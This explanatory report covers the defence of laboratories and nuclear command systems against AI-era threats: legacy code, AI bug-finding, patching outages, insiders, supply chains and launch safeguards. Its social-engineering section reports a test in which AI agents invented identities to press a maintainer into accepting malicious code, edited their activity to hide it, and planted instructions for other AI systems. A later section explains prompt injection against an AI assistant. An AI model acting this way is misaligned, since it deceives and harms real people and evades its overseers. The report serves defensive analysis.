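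Google's approach works for a product that gets new code every month, but a twenty-year-old controller gets almost none, so somebody would have to rewrite its existing code. If a regulator approved the old program based on particular tests, the new one needs much of that evidence again. Other equipment may depend on undocumented quirks, such as a short delay that happens to give a valve time to close. The engineers who knew about the delay may have retired, and the manufacturer may have lost the original code. A rewrite can also introduce mistakes into a program that has run safely for decades. The Little Bird method, which puts a compartment around the old program, avoids much of this work, but it needs a processor that can run seL4, and many old controllers don't have one.

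### Project Glasswing

AI can find flaws in code that nobody is going to rewrite. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

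Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The results show how much human work each discovered flaw requires.

| Open-source results by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
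| Checked flaws that people also rated as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that scanned their own code with another Claude model fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster largely because the companies did not have to wait for volunteers.

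By September, repairs to open-source projects had not caught up with Anthropic's findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, while its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421. Even the higher figure is under 2 percent of the total. Maintainers rated 51 percent of the flaws as serious, compared with 92 percent for the model. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but his figures come from Anthropic's own records. Schneier, a well-known security writer, complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic releases too few details for outsiders to check its claims. He also disputes that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

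These percentages probably understate how quickly flaws are fixed, because some findings are false or trivial and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The backlog is still dangerous because other people can find the same flaws; maintainers had already fixed 18 of these flaws before Anthropic contacted them.

The cost of searching for flaws is no longer much of an obstacle. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. For under £150, one model found a five-step route to other users' data that AISI's engineers thought an ordinary review would probably have missed. Asking a model to read the source code seemed the cheapest method but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to sort serious problems from false alarms. A university laboratory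 could more easily afford the model than the engineers needed to check its findings.

### AI-written proofs and translations

AI could also write the proofs, which would reduce the largest part of the work of building systems like seL4. Bursuc and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write code for each, with a proof that the code met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which works with Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since and would probably score much higher now, but the tasks were much smaller than verifying an operating system.

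If proofs become easy to produce, the specification will be the weak point. An AI that writes both the specification and the code could prove that a laboratory freezer opens only for two different badges, and the proof checker would accept it. But one person might have both badges, and someone who knows the laboratory would still have to notice that.

Automated translation could speed up the rewriting of old code. DARPA began a programme in 2024 to translate C into Rust automatically. In *Syzygy* (2024), Shetty and colleagues used AI to translate a compression program of about 3,000 lines into safe Rust, and tested the result against the original. AI can presumably handle larger programs now. But the tests show only that the two versions agree on the inputs tried. A regulator will want more evidence than that for a reactor or an airlock, so faster translation may not speed up approval.

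### The patching race and the November outages

A fix doesn't protect anyone until they install it, and its release can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find out what changed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use AI to make these comparisons.

Suppose a laboratory's equipment needs 10 security fixes a year, attackers can exploit each flaw one day after its fix comes out, and the laboratory installs fixes after 90 days. Each flaw is then exploitable for 89 days, so on an average day the laboratory has 10 × 89 / 365, or about 2.4, exploitable flaws. Installing fixes after seven days reduces this to 0.16. If AI increases the number of fixes to 100 a year, the figures become 24 and 1.6. Even a laboratory that installs fixes after seven days would then usually have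 an exploitable flaw, so it would also need other defences, such as separate networks and physical interlocks.

Attackers don't use most flaws. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, specialists knew of 1,363 that attackers had exploited, or about 1.4 percent. An operator with few staff can sensibly fix these exploited flaws first. But an attacker targeting a particular laboratory may well use a flaw that nobody else has exploited.

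Installing fixes quickly can also be risky. In October 2026, AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, and organisations rushed to update. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses to share classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that PHP patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, including at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The agency referred to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its critical capabilities still worked, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications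 network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the American air traffic system also had failures within about a week. Officials found no sign of an attack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It also fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted by The Straits Times, says emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

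In a high-consequence system, a faulty update can block a necessary action, just as an attack could. Operators can reduce this risk by testing each update on spare equipment, installing it on one duplicate system before the other, and keeping the old version ready to restore. These steps take days or weeks, during which attackers can study the fix.

### Will old equipment keep attackers ahead?

In the long run, AI may help defenders more than attackers. A program has a limited number of flaws, and developers can use the best models to find them before release. Anthropic expects a risky period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them, followed by far better protected software and much less hacking. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, calls AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, but Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University,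 says AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

Firefox is a good example for the optimists because Mozilla controls the code and can send users a repaired version within days. Old industrial equipment may have no manufacturer left to write a fix and no safe time to install one. Clayton told Congress that ageing computer systems are becoming outdated much faster. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of those in use today will still be running in 2036. AISI measures the growth of AI hacking skill in months. The optimists may therefore be right about browsers and phones, while laboratories and power stations remain easier to attack for another decade. Owners can shorten that period by first replacing the few devices that could cause the worst outcomes.

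Some people argue instead that old and obscure systems are safer, and there is some evidence that age helps. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. But code improves with age because people keep finding and fixing its flaws, and nobody does that for an abandoned controller. Even in seL4, which specialists had examined for more than 15 years, the cache flaw lasted until 2026.

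The evidence that obscurity protects systems is weaker. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that only Boeing's engineers had access to the Little Bird, yet hired attackers took it over. DARPA says such equipment has become a more attractive target partly because manufacturers now build more standard software into it. Even a classified network can contain ordinary software. If PHP updates brought down the NSA's network, it presumably ran the same language as millions of websites.

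Old systems often have few connections to other networks and few copies for an attacker to practise on. These advantages come from how the owner built and guarded the system, so a replacement can keep them. A new controller can also stay off the network and have a secret design, and its manufacturer will still be there to fix it.

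## Protecting against deceived staff, insiders and compromised suppliers

A controller with no software flaws will still accept commands from anyone who has the right password. An attacker who cannot break a technical barrier may deceive, recruit or coerce an authorised person, or alter a product before the site receives it. A laboratory technician might unlock a containment door because she received a forged message that an inspector had approved the work, or because a criminal has paid or threatened her. The door's controller might also arrive with malicious software installed, in which case the attack could succeed without anyone at the laboratory doing anything wrong.

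Security specialists call this kind of deception social engineering. AI can reduce the work involved, because one model can research and write to hundreds of employees at once. If a site has 200 employees and each has a 1 percent chance of falling for a well-made deception, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The site therefore needs procedures that still work after somebody has been deceived, because telling staff to be careful won't solve this.

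### Invented identities on GitHub

In July 2026 some AI agents tried social engineering on real people without being instructed to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

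In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it thought several cases had come close to causing harm because only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

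The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs without this mistake. AISI does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real. Its staff stopped the test within about an hour of the first alert, but the activity had already been going on for three days.

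People have used the same tactic more patiently. In 2024 a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful code for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control, which he eventually did. An AI agent could maintain many such relationships at once. Not all attempts by AI have failed. Digital Health Insights reports that in one of Anthropic's test incidents that summer, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

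### Donors, debaters and vetted staff

AI is also good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked volunteers to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. AI shifted the ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions and had spent an average of eight hours on paid research. In a separate experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

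This is weak evidence that AI could recruit a vetted employee. The volunteers lost nothing by changing an opinion, and the researchers had supplied the pound, whereas a scientist who hands over a pathogen knows that it is a serious crime. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, so a recruiter who needed lasting cooperation would have to keep persuading the employee.

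The study is more relevant to deception, because a deceived employee can remain completely loyal. Volunteers were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Background checks do not make staff better at spotting forgeries, and an attacker may only need to make a request look routine.

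AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. A site might therefore accept requests for critical actions only on a short form with fixed fields and no room for a long argument. Nobody seems to have tested this on vetted staff, and a short lie can still deceive them.

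### Two people and one screen

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a critical step. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires a team of at least two qualified people who each know the safety requirements of the task and can promptly detect a wrong act. A violation occurs whenever a lone person could tamper with a weapon, even if they do not. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team.

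If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of deceiving each of two people, and they judge independently, the chance of deceiving both is 0.01 percent. But if both rely on the same screen, an attacker who falsifies it may deceive them together, another common-cause failure that raises the chance back to about 1 percent.

A second person may not help even when correct information is available. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 48 students working alone and 48 pairs operated a simplified flight simulator. An automated aid gave them six wrong instructions, which their instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong, yet on average they followed 3.25 of the six, and the pairs did no better than the students working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" made no difference. Students whose training explained people's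 tendency to trust automation made an average of 2.59 errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The students were not professionals, and the second member of each pair also had arithmetic to do, but Skitka notes that a related study found the same problem in crews of two pilots.

People also skip the second check or do it badly. Some of the best public evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a dangerous drug. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites observational studies in which nurses made the required checks for between half and almost all doses. The quality of the checks was worse. In one Australian children's hospital, researchers observed 3,563 doses that required a second nurse.

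| Check on doses that required a second nurse | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent check | 1.0% |
| "Primed" check, in which the first nurse's answer could influence the second | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 6.5% |

Nurses were less likely to check a drug when they were busy, could not find a colleague or trusted the person who had prepared it. Junior nurses hesitated to challenge senior ones. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw little point in checking an unchanged dose again, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is usually sound for a drug, but an attacker may change something after it was last checked.

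Nuclear crews have stricter discipline and fewer interruptions, so hospital figures probably overstate how often they skip checks. But they do break rules. Time reported that at least twice in one year, American missile officers had left a blast door open while one of the two slept, and that similar violations had often gone undetected. Because signatures alone are not enough to measure compliance, a site can occasionally plant a harmless error and see whether the second person catches it.

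### Call-backs, split duties and delays

A call-back protects against impersonation. An employee who receives an unusual request ends the conversation and calls the supposed sender on a number the site already had on paper. In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first message but was reassured by the familiar faces, which were not independent evidence because they all appeared on the same call. A telephone call to the real finance chief would probably have exposed the fraud.

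Splitting duties prevents any one person from completing a dangerous task alone. For example, one scientist can request a pathogen transfer, another can approve it and a third can count the vials. Similarly, the U.S. Air Force bars the people who store and account for tamper-evident seals from being responsible for installing them. Splitting duties costs less than keeping two people together all the time, but it works only if each person really checks the task before passing it on.

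Social engineers often invent a deadline so the victim has no time to think. A right to delay lets any employee pause a request for a fixed time, without punishment if the request turns out to be genuine. A laboratory can usually wait an hour before moving a vial, but not before restarting failed ventilation. Similarly, the Air Force allows exceptions to the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to staff or to a weapon's security. Such exceptions are necessary, but they make a convincing false alarm more dangerous, so staff need a quick way to confirm an emergency without relying on the system that reported it.

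| Procedure | Result if both people see the same false screen |
|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Both may approve the wrong action unless one checks something independent of the screen |
| Personnel reliability screening | It gives no protection, because honest people act on the false information |
| Call-back | It works if the person called has separate information, and fails if that person reads the same database |
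| Split duties | They work if one duty involves physical evidence, such as counting vials |
| Right to delay | It gives people time to check, but the screen may still be false when the delay ends |

The cheapest improvement is often to give the second person a different source of information. One person could read the control screen while the other reads a mechanical pressure gauge, and each could write down a value before hearing the other's. Writing the values down first also prevents the primed checks that were so common in the Australian hospital.

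### Screening staff and its costs

Facilities need other procedures to guard against insiders who intend harm. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. According to the National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of an Army infectious disease laboratory, was responsible. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

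Personnel reliability programmes are meant to identify dangerous insiders. They may include background investigations, medical and psychological examinations, drug tests, lie-detector tests, credit checks and continued monitoring. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended against requiring a national programme for laboratories. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), found very little evidence that many of these assessments could identify a dangerous insider.

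Because attackers are rare, even a good test will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 with access to pathogens is planning an attack, and a test detects 90 percent of attackers but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. For every 10,000 people tested, it will flag about 500 innocent people, and the chance that a flagged person is an attacker will be about 1 in 560. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed the existing federal security check. NSABB took this as a sign that institutions had already screened out unsuitable people, but it could also mean that the check is bad at finding dangerous ones.

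A check at hiring also cannot detect later changes. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives one example of an insider as an employee who misuses a pathogen after a major life event. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must therefore keep assessing their staff and let them report concerns about themselves and each other. These reports may be more useful than another psychological test, because colleagues see each other every day.

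Such monitoring also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. NSABB warned that strict programmes could drive talented young scientists into other fields, push research abroad, and isolate the researchers who remain, which might increase the insider threat. A later presentation by an NSABB working group noted that debt has many causes, that social media profiles may be inaccurate, and that some states may prohibit drug tests. It also noted that a two-person rule in a laboratory can take a lot of staff time and sometimes make work less safe. One reason is that the second person may also be exposed to the pathogen.

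Employees who expect depression or debt to end their careers have good reason to hide these problems. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages laboratories to let staff give up access temporarily, for example during a long illness, and does not require laboratories to report these absences to the government. Records of employees' debts, illnesses and family troubles are also a risk, because they would be extremely useful to someone trying to recruit an insider, especially with AI to sort them. Sites should collect only the information they will use and protect it as carefully as the pathogen inventory.

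### SolarWinds and the limits of a signature

Even trustworthy staff can install a compromised product. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence officers got into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program. They added malicious code during the build, so programmers who reviewed the source code would not have seen it. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020, about nine months after the first malicious updates went out.

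The tampered SolarWinds update had a valid signature, because the signature showed only that the file came from SolarWinds. Reproducible builds can detect this kind of tampering. Several independent groups compile the same source code, using a process that should produce an identical file every time, and compare the results. If the manufacturer's file differs from the others, something went wrong during its build. The groups need separate computers and preferably separate tools, because a compromised tool they all used could give them the same bad file. They also need the source code, which many makers of industrial equipment keep secret, although a large buyer could require the maker to show it to an independent inspector.

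Reproducible builds do not protect against malicious code in the source itself, which is where the agent in AISI's test tried to put it. People still have to review changes to the source, and someone other than the author should approve each change. Reviewers should judge the code and ignore how many supporters it appears to have, because an AI agent can invent any number of them.

Hardware is harder to check because two chips that look the same may behave differently. In September 2024, pagers that Israel had fitted with explosives before delivery blew up across Lebanon, killing and injuring bystanders as well as members of the armed group Hezbollah. Hezbollah had reportedly put some of the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. A buyer can X-ray equipment, measure its power use, or take samples apart and compare them with a trusted design. Sampling is good at revealing widespread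 tampering but will probably miss a single altered board. If 30 boards in a shipment of 100 contain an alteration that inspectors would recognise, taking ten apart has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one board is altered, the chance is 10 percent.

A site can make it difficult for an attacker to target a critical position by keeping secret where each board will be installed. If the site buys 100 ordinary boards and picks one at random for that position, an attacker who has altered one of them has a 1 percent chance of reaching it. This doesn't work for custom parts, because the manufacturer can tell what they are for.

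Buying from dissimilar sources prevents one compromised supplier from controlling everything. If each of two suppliers has an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised, and a dangerous action requires agreement between their devices, the chance that attackers control both is 0.04 percent. But attackers who control either device can block a necessary action, and the chance of that is about 4 percent, double the chance with a single supplier. This arrangement therefore makes more sense for a pathogen freezer, which can stay shut for a while, than for ventilation that has to keep running. Any chip or software that the two products share would remove much of the benefit.

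### AI assistants as insiders

An AI assistant with access to a laboratory's documents, email and maintenance software has some of the access of an employee. An outsider may be able to give it orders without exploiting debts or threatening family, as they might to recruit a human insider. A language model receives its user's request and the document it is reading as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document for the model to follow, which is known as prompt injection.

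A ventilation contractor's report could contain a hidden instruction to send the building plans to an outside address. If an engineer asked an AI assistant to summarise the report, the assistant might treat the hidden text as part of its task, find the plans and email them. The engineer would see an ordinary summary. AI systems can also plant such instructions. One of the agents in AISI's test put malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and carry them out.

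Developers train models to ignore such instructions and filter incoming documents, but these measures do not always work. Limiting permissions is more reliable. The assistant in this example could leak the plans because it could read untrusted documents, access confidential files and send messages outside. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the assistant had no way to send data out, it might still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't leak the plans.

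An assistant that can change equipment settings needs stricter limits, because a misleading document could then cause physical harm. It should have no access to critical controls, including indirect access through an engineer's password or permission to approve software updates. These limits sacrifice some speed, since an assistant might respond to an intrusion much faster than staff can. A site can keep some of that benefit by letting the assistant disconnect office computers, where a mistake is annoying but reversible, while a person makes any change to the fans or doors.

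A second AI assistant is a poor substitute for a second person, because two copies of the same model may follow the same hidden instruction, and even separate agents may cooperate. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. Vetting an assistant once is also not enough, because a supplier's update can suddenly change its behaviour.

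Human approval can also fail. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that people who rely too much on an automated system may lose meaningful control over it. An engineer who approves 50 sensible recommendations may barely read the next one. The approval screen should therefore show the exact action and the original sensor reading beside the assistant's explanation, and the engineer should confirm critical readings at the equipment. The danger is greater when an assistant advises a nuclear commander, because bad advice could cause a catastrophe even if the assistant has no permission to operate anything.

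## Preventing an unauthorised nuclear launch

Bad advice from an AI assistant might lead a commander to order a launch. An intruder who wants a launch without a genuine order has to get past different safeguards: codes, keys, crews and devices inside the weapon.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets out the basic requirement that an American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the two halves positive and negative control. Measures that strengthen one often weaken the other.

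When technicians service a Minuteman, the American land-based missile, they use extra pins or hand-operated switches to prevent a launch. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, points out that the Air Force could keep these measures in place every day. They can't be undone over a network, so they would protect very well against hackers. But a maintenance team would have to visit each missile before it could fire, and an enemy might destroy the missiles first.

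Efforts to ensure that nuclear weapons can always be launched when ordered can weaken safeguards against unauthorised launch. Blair (2014), a Princeton researcher and former missile launch officer, describes declassified Cold War studies which found that a few Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and cut off their orders. Successive presidents gave senior subordinates conditional authority to launch. This made retaliation harder to block, but it also meant more people could start a nuclear war.

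The missile crews' voting system is a compromise between being able to launch after an enemy attack and preventing an unauthorised launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews are enough to launch (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Suppose that each crew independently has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and a 1 percent chance of being deceived by a forged order. If one vote were enough, there would be a 97 percent chance that enough crews survived to launch, but a 5 percent chance that a forged order succeeded. Requiring two votes lowers those chances to about 81 percent and 0.1 percent.

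| Votes required | Chance that enough crews survive to carry out a real order | Chance that enough crews obey a forged order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring two votes looks sensible on these invented numbers. But all five crews receive the same message, so a forgery that deceived one crew would probably deceive the others. The last column would then be close to 1 in 100 in every row. Most of the protection against forgery therefore has to come from how crews authenticate the order.

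### From the president to the crews

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, although officers must refuse an illegal one. Much of what the public knows about how an order is carried out comes from former officials, and some details may be wrong or out of date.

The president contacts a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new random code every day. The code does not unlock any weapon. If the order came outside a crisis, the officers would also ask questions. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own staff why the president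 was calling about nuclear weapons. In a crisis, officers would have less reason and less time to ask questions.

The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. The centre sends it by several routes at once, including satellites and very low-frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines. An enemy would have to block every route to stop the order. Crews rely on the codes in the message, whichever route it took.

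Each crew opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. Missile crews enter the plan and the unlock codes, and the two officers in each crew turn their keys together at the set time. On a submarine, the captain and his deputy take a firing key from a safe, and a launch reportedly requires four people. The Department of Defense says that submarine and bomber crews also need a code from outside to use their weapons. Borja notes that missile crews also lack some of the codes they need, so corrupt officers could not launch on their own.

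| Step | Human safeguard | Cryptographic safeguard | Mechanical safeguard | Digital safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President gives the order | Officers can question it | Identification code | The code is on a physical card | Secure communications equipment |
| Command centre sends it | Officers prepare the message | Encryption and authentication codes | None described publicly | Several independent transmission routes |
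| Crews check it | Two people compare the codes | Sealed codes | Locked safes | Computers that receive the message |
| Crews act on it | Several people act together | Unlock codes | Keys | Computers that count the crews' votes |
| Weapon arms | A person supplies the signal of intent | Lock code, on weapons that have one | Switches and parts that fail safely | Electronics that check codes and flight data |

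A very capable AI is no better than anyone else at guessing a random code. It would be more useful for stealing codes, deceiving the people who handle them, or finding a flaw in the equipment that checks them.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming without the correct code. Hays describes PALs as the last technical safeguard on most American weapons and writes that their designers deliberately slowed the process to leave time for human oversight. The workings of modern PALs are secret, so Bellovin, a security researcher, could offer only documented history and speculation in the talk *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

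Some PALs reportedly have a limited-try lockout, which disables the lock after a few wrong codes. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock has a six-digit code and allows ten tries. There are a million possible codes, so someone who tries ten different ones at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Without the lockout, a machine that tried one code per second would find the right one within 12 days. However, with the lockout, a run of wrong codes could also leave the rightful owner with a weapon that does not work.

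These odds apply only to guessing. Someone who has stolen the code succeeds on the first try, because the lock accepts the correct code from anyone. If the code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the risk from guessing. Doubling the length of the code would barely change the overall risk. To reduce it, a site has to limit who knows the code, split it between people, and change it when it may have leaked.

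A code is also useless if the people it should restrain already know it. Blair (2015) claims that, until 1977, Minuteman crews had to set their unlocking panel to eight zeroes before they could launch, and that they all knew this. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeroes to enable or launch a Minuteman. Someone with ten guesses has a 1 in 10 million chance of finding a random eight-digit code, but if Blair is right, this code gave no protection against the crews, presumably because somebody cared more about a quick launch.

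Even a good lock may only delay a thief. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says such measures are meant to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, which leaves open the possibility that a thief with enough time could get past them. Some weapons also have a system that automatically damages critical parts when it detects tampering, or one that lets staff disable the weapon by hand. A given weapon may not have all of these features, so guards still have to recover a stolen weapon quickly.

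### Strong links and weak links

Other devices inside the warhead mainly prevent accidents. A barrier that keeps out electrical energy encloses the parts that set off a nuclear explosion. A switch in the barrier, called a strong link, lets energy through only when it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses, and it locks if the pattern is wrong. Designers choose patterns that lightning or static electricity would not produce.

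Modern American weapons have two independent strong links. The first opens in response to a signal of human intent. A person must enter this signal, and the weapon may not store it. The second depends on environmental sensing devices, such as accelerometers, which detect whether the weapon is moving as it would on the way to a target. A warhead in a storage bunker does not move this way, so the second link should not open.

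A weak link, by contrast, is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate but that fails early in a fire or crash. If a bomber carrying a weapon catches fire, the heat destroys the weak link first. By the time the fire is hot enough to damage a strong link, the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.

American designers must keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash. These figures do not cover deliberate attacks.

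The devices still limit what an intruder could achieve over a network. Malware in the warhead could not find the intent signal, because it is not stored there, and no message can put a stored warhead into flight. But *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* warns that a vulnerability could enter a weapon's electronics at any point from manufacture to final assembly, so even safeguards inside the weapon depend on trustworthy suppliers.

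### Fifty missiles out of contact

In 2010, a failure at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming caused the Air Force to lose control of working missiles. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on Air Force documents, reports that a maintenance worker had installed a new circuit card about ten hours earlier. The card came loose by a sixteenth of an inch. Launch centres normally take turns to query each missile's status, but the queries fell out of step and blocked each other. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares this to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews needed about 45 minutes to isolate the fault.

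The missiles made up a ninth of the American land-based force. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon* reports that the Air Force never lost the ability to launch them. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that an airborne crew could have taken over on the president's orders.

The failure may have weakened protection against an unauthorised launch more than it hindered an authorised one. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, a former launch officer explains that the underground centres had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. Normally, a second launch centre monitors the commands that the first one sends. A saboteur who cut the connection would therefore remove a safeguard as well as obstruct a real order. The Air Force sent guards to all 50 sites to check that nobody had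 broken in, which took several hours.

The backup aircraft protects against the loss of the ground crews, but the missiles need radio receivers to pick up its signals, and the same article raises the possibility that hackers could use those receivers. Removing them would close that route but make it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation.

Similar failures had occurred twice in 1998, and an Air Force spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) believed that both of the other missile bases had experienced one about a decade before. So an organisation with strict procedures and plenty of money did not prevent a problem it had already met.

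### Submarines without external locks, and Perimeter

British missile submarines reportedly have no lock that requires a code from shore, so the crew can launch without outside help, although several people have to act together. Britain normally keeps only one of these submarines on patrol, and if an attack destroyed the government, a submarine that needed a code from shore could be unable to retaliate. Each prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the captains what to do if they lose all contact. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry similar orders.

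Britain's missile submarines have no external lock on their weapons, so there is no unlocking code on shore for an intruder to steal or withhold. The restraint on the crew is almost entirely human, so Britain depends heavily on their judgement and on the authentication of real orders. The submarines also use ordinary software, including a customised version of Windows XP that VICE News reports the Royal Navy installed in 2008, six years before Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for XP. The submarines reportedly have special safeguards.

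Russia's Perimeter system gives even higher priority to "always". The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers have described roughly how it worked. The leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. That crew could fire special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces.

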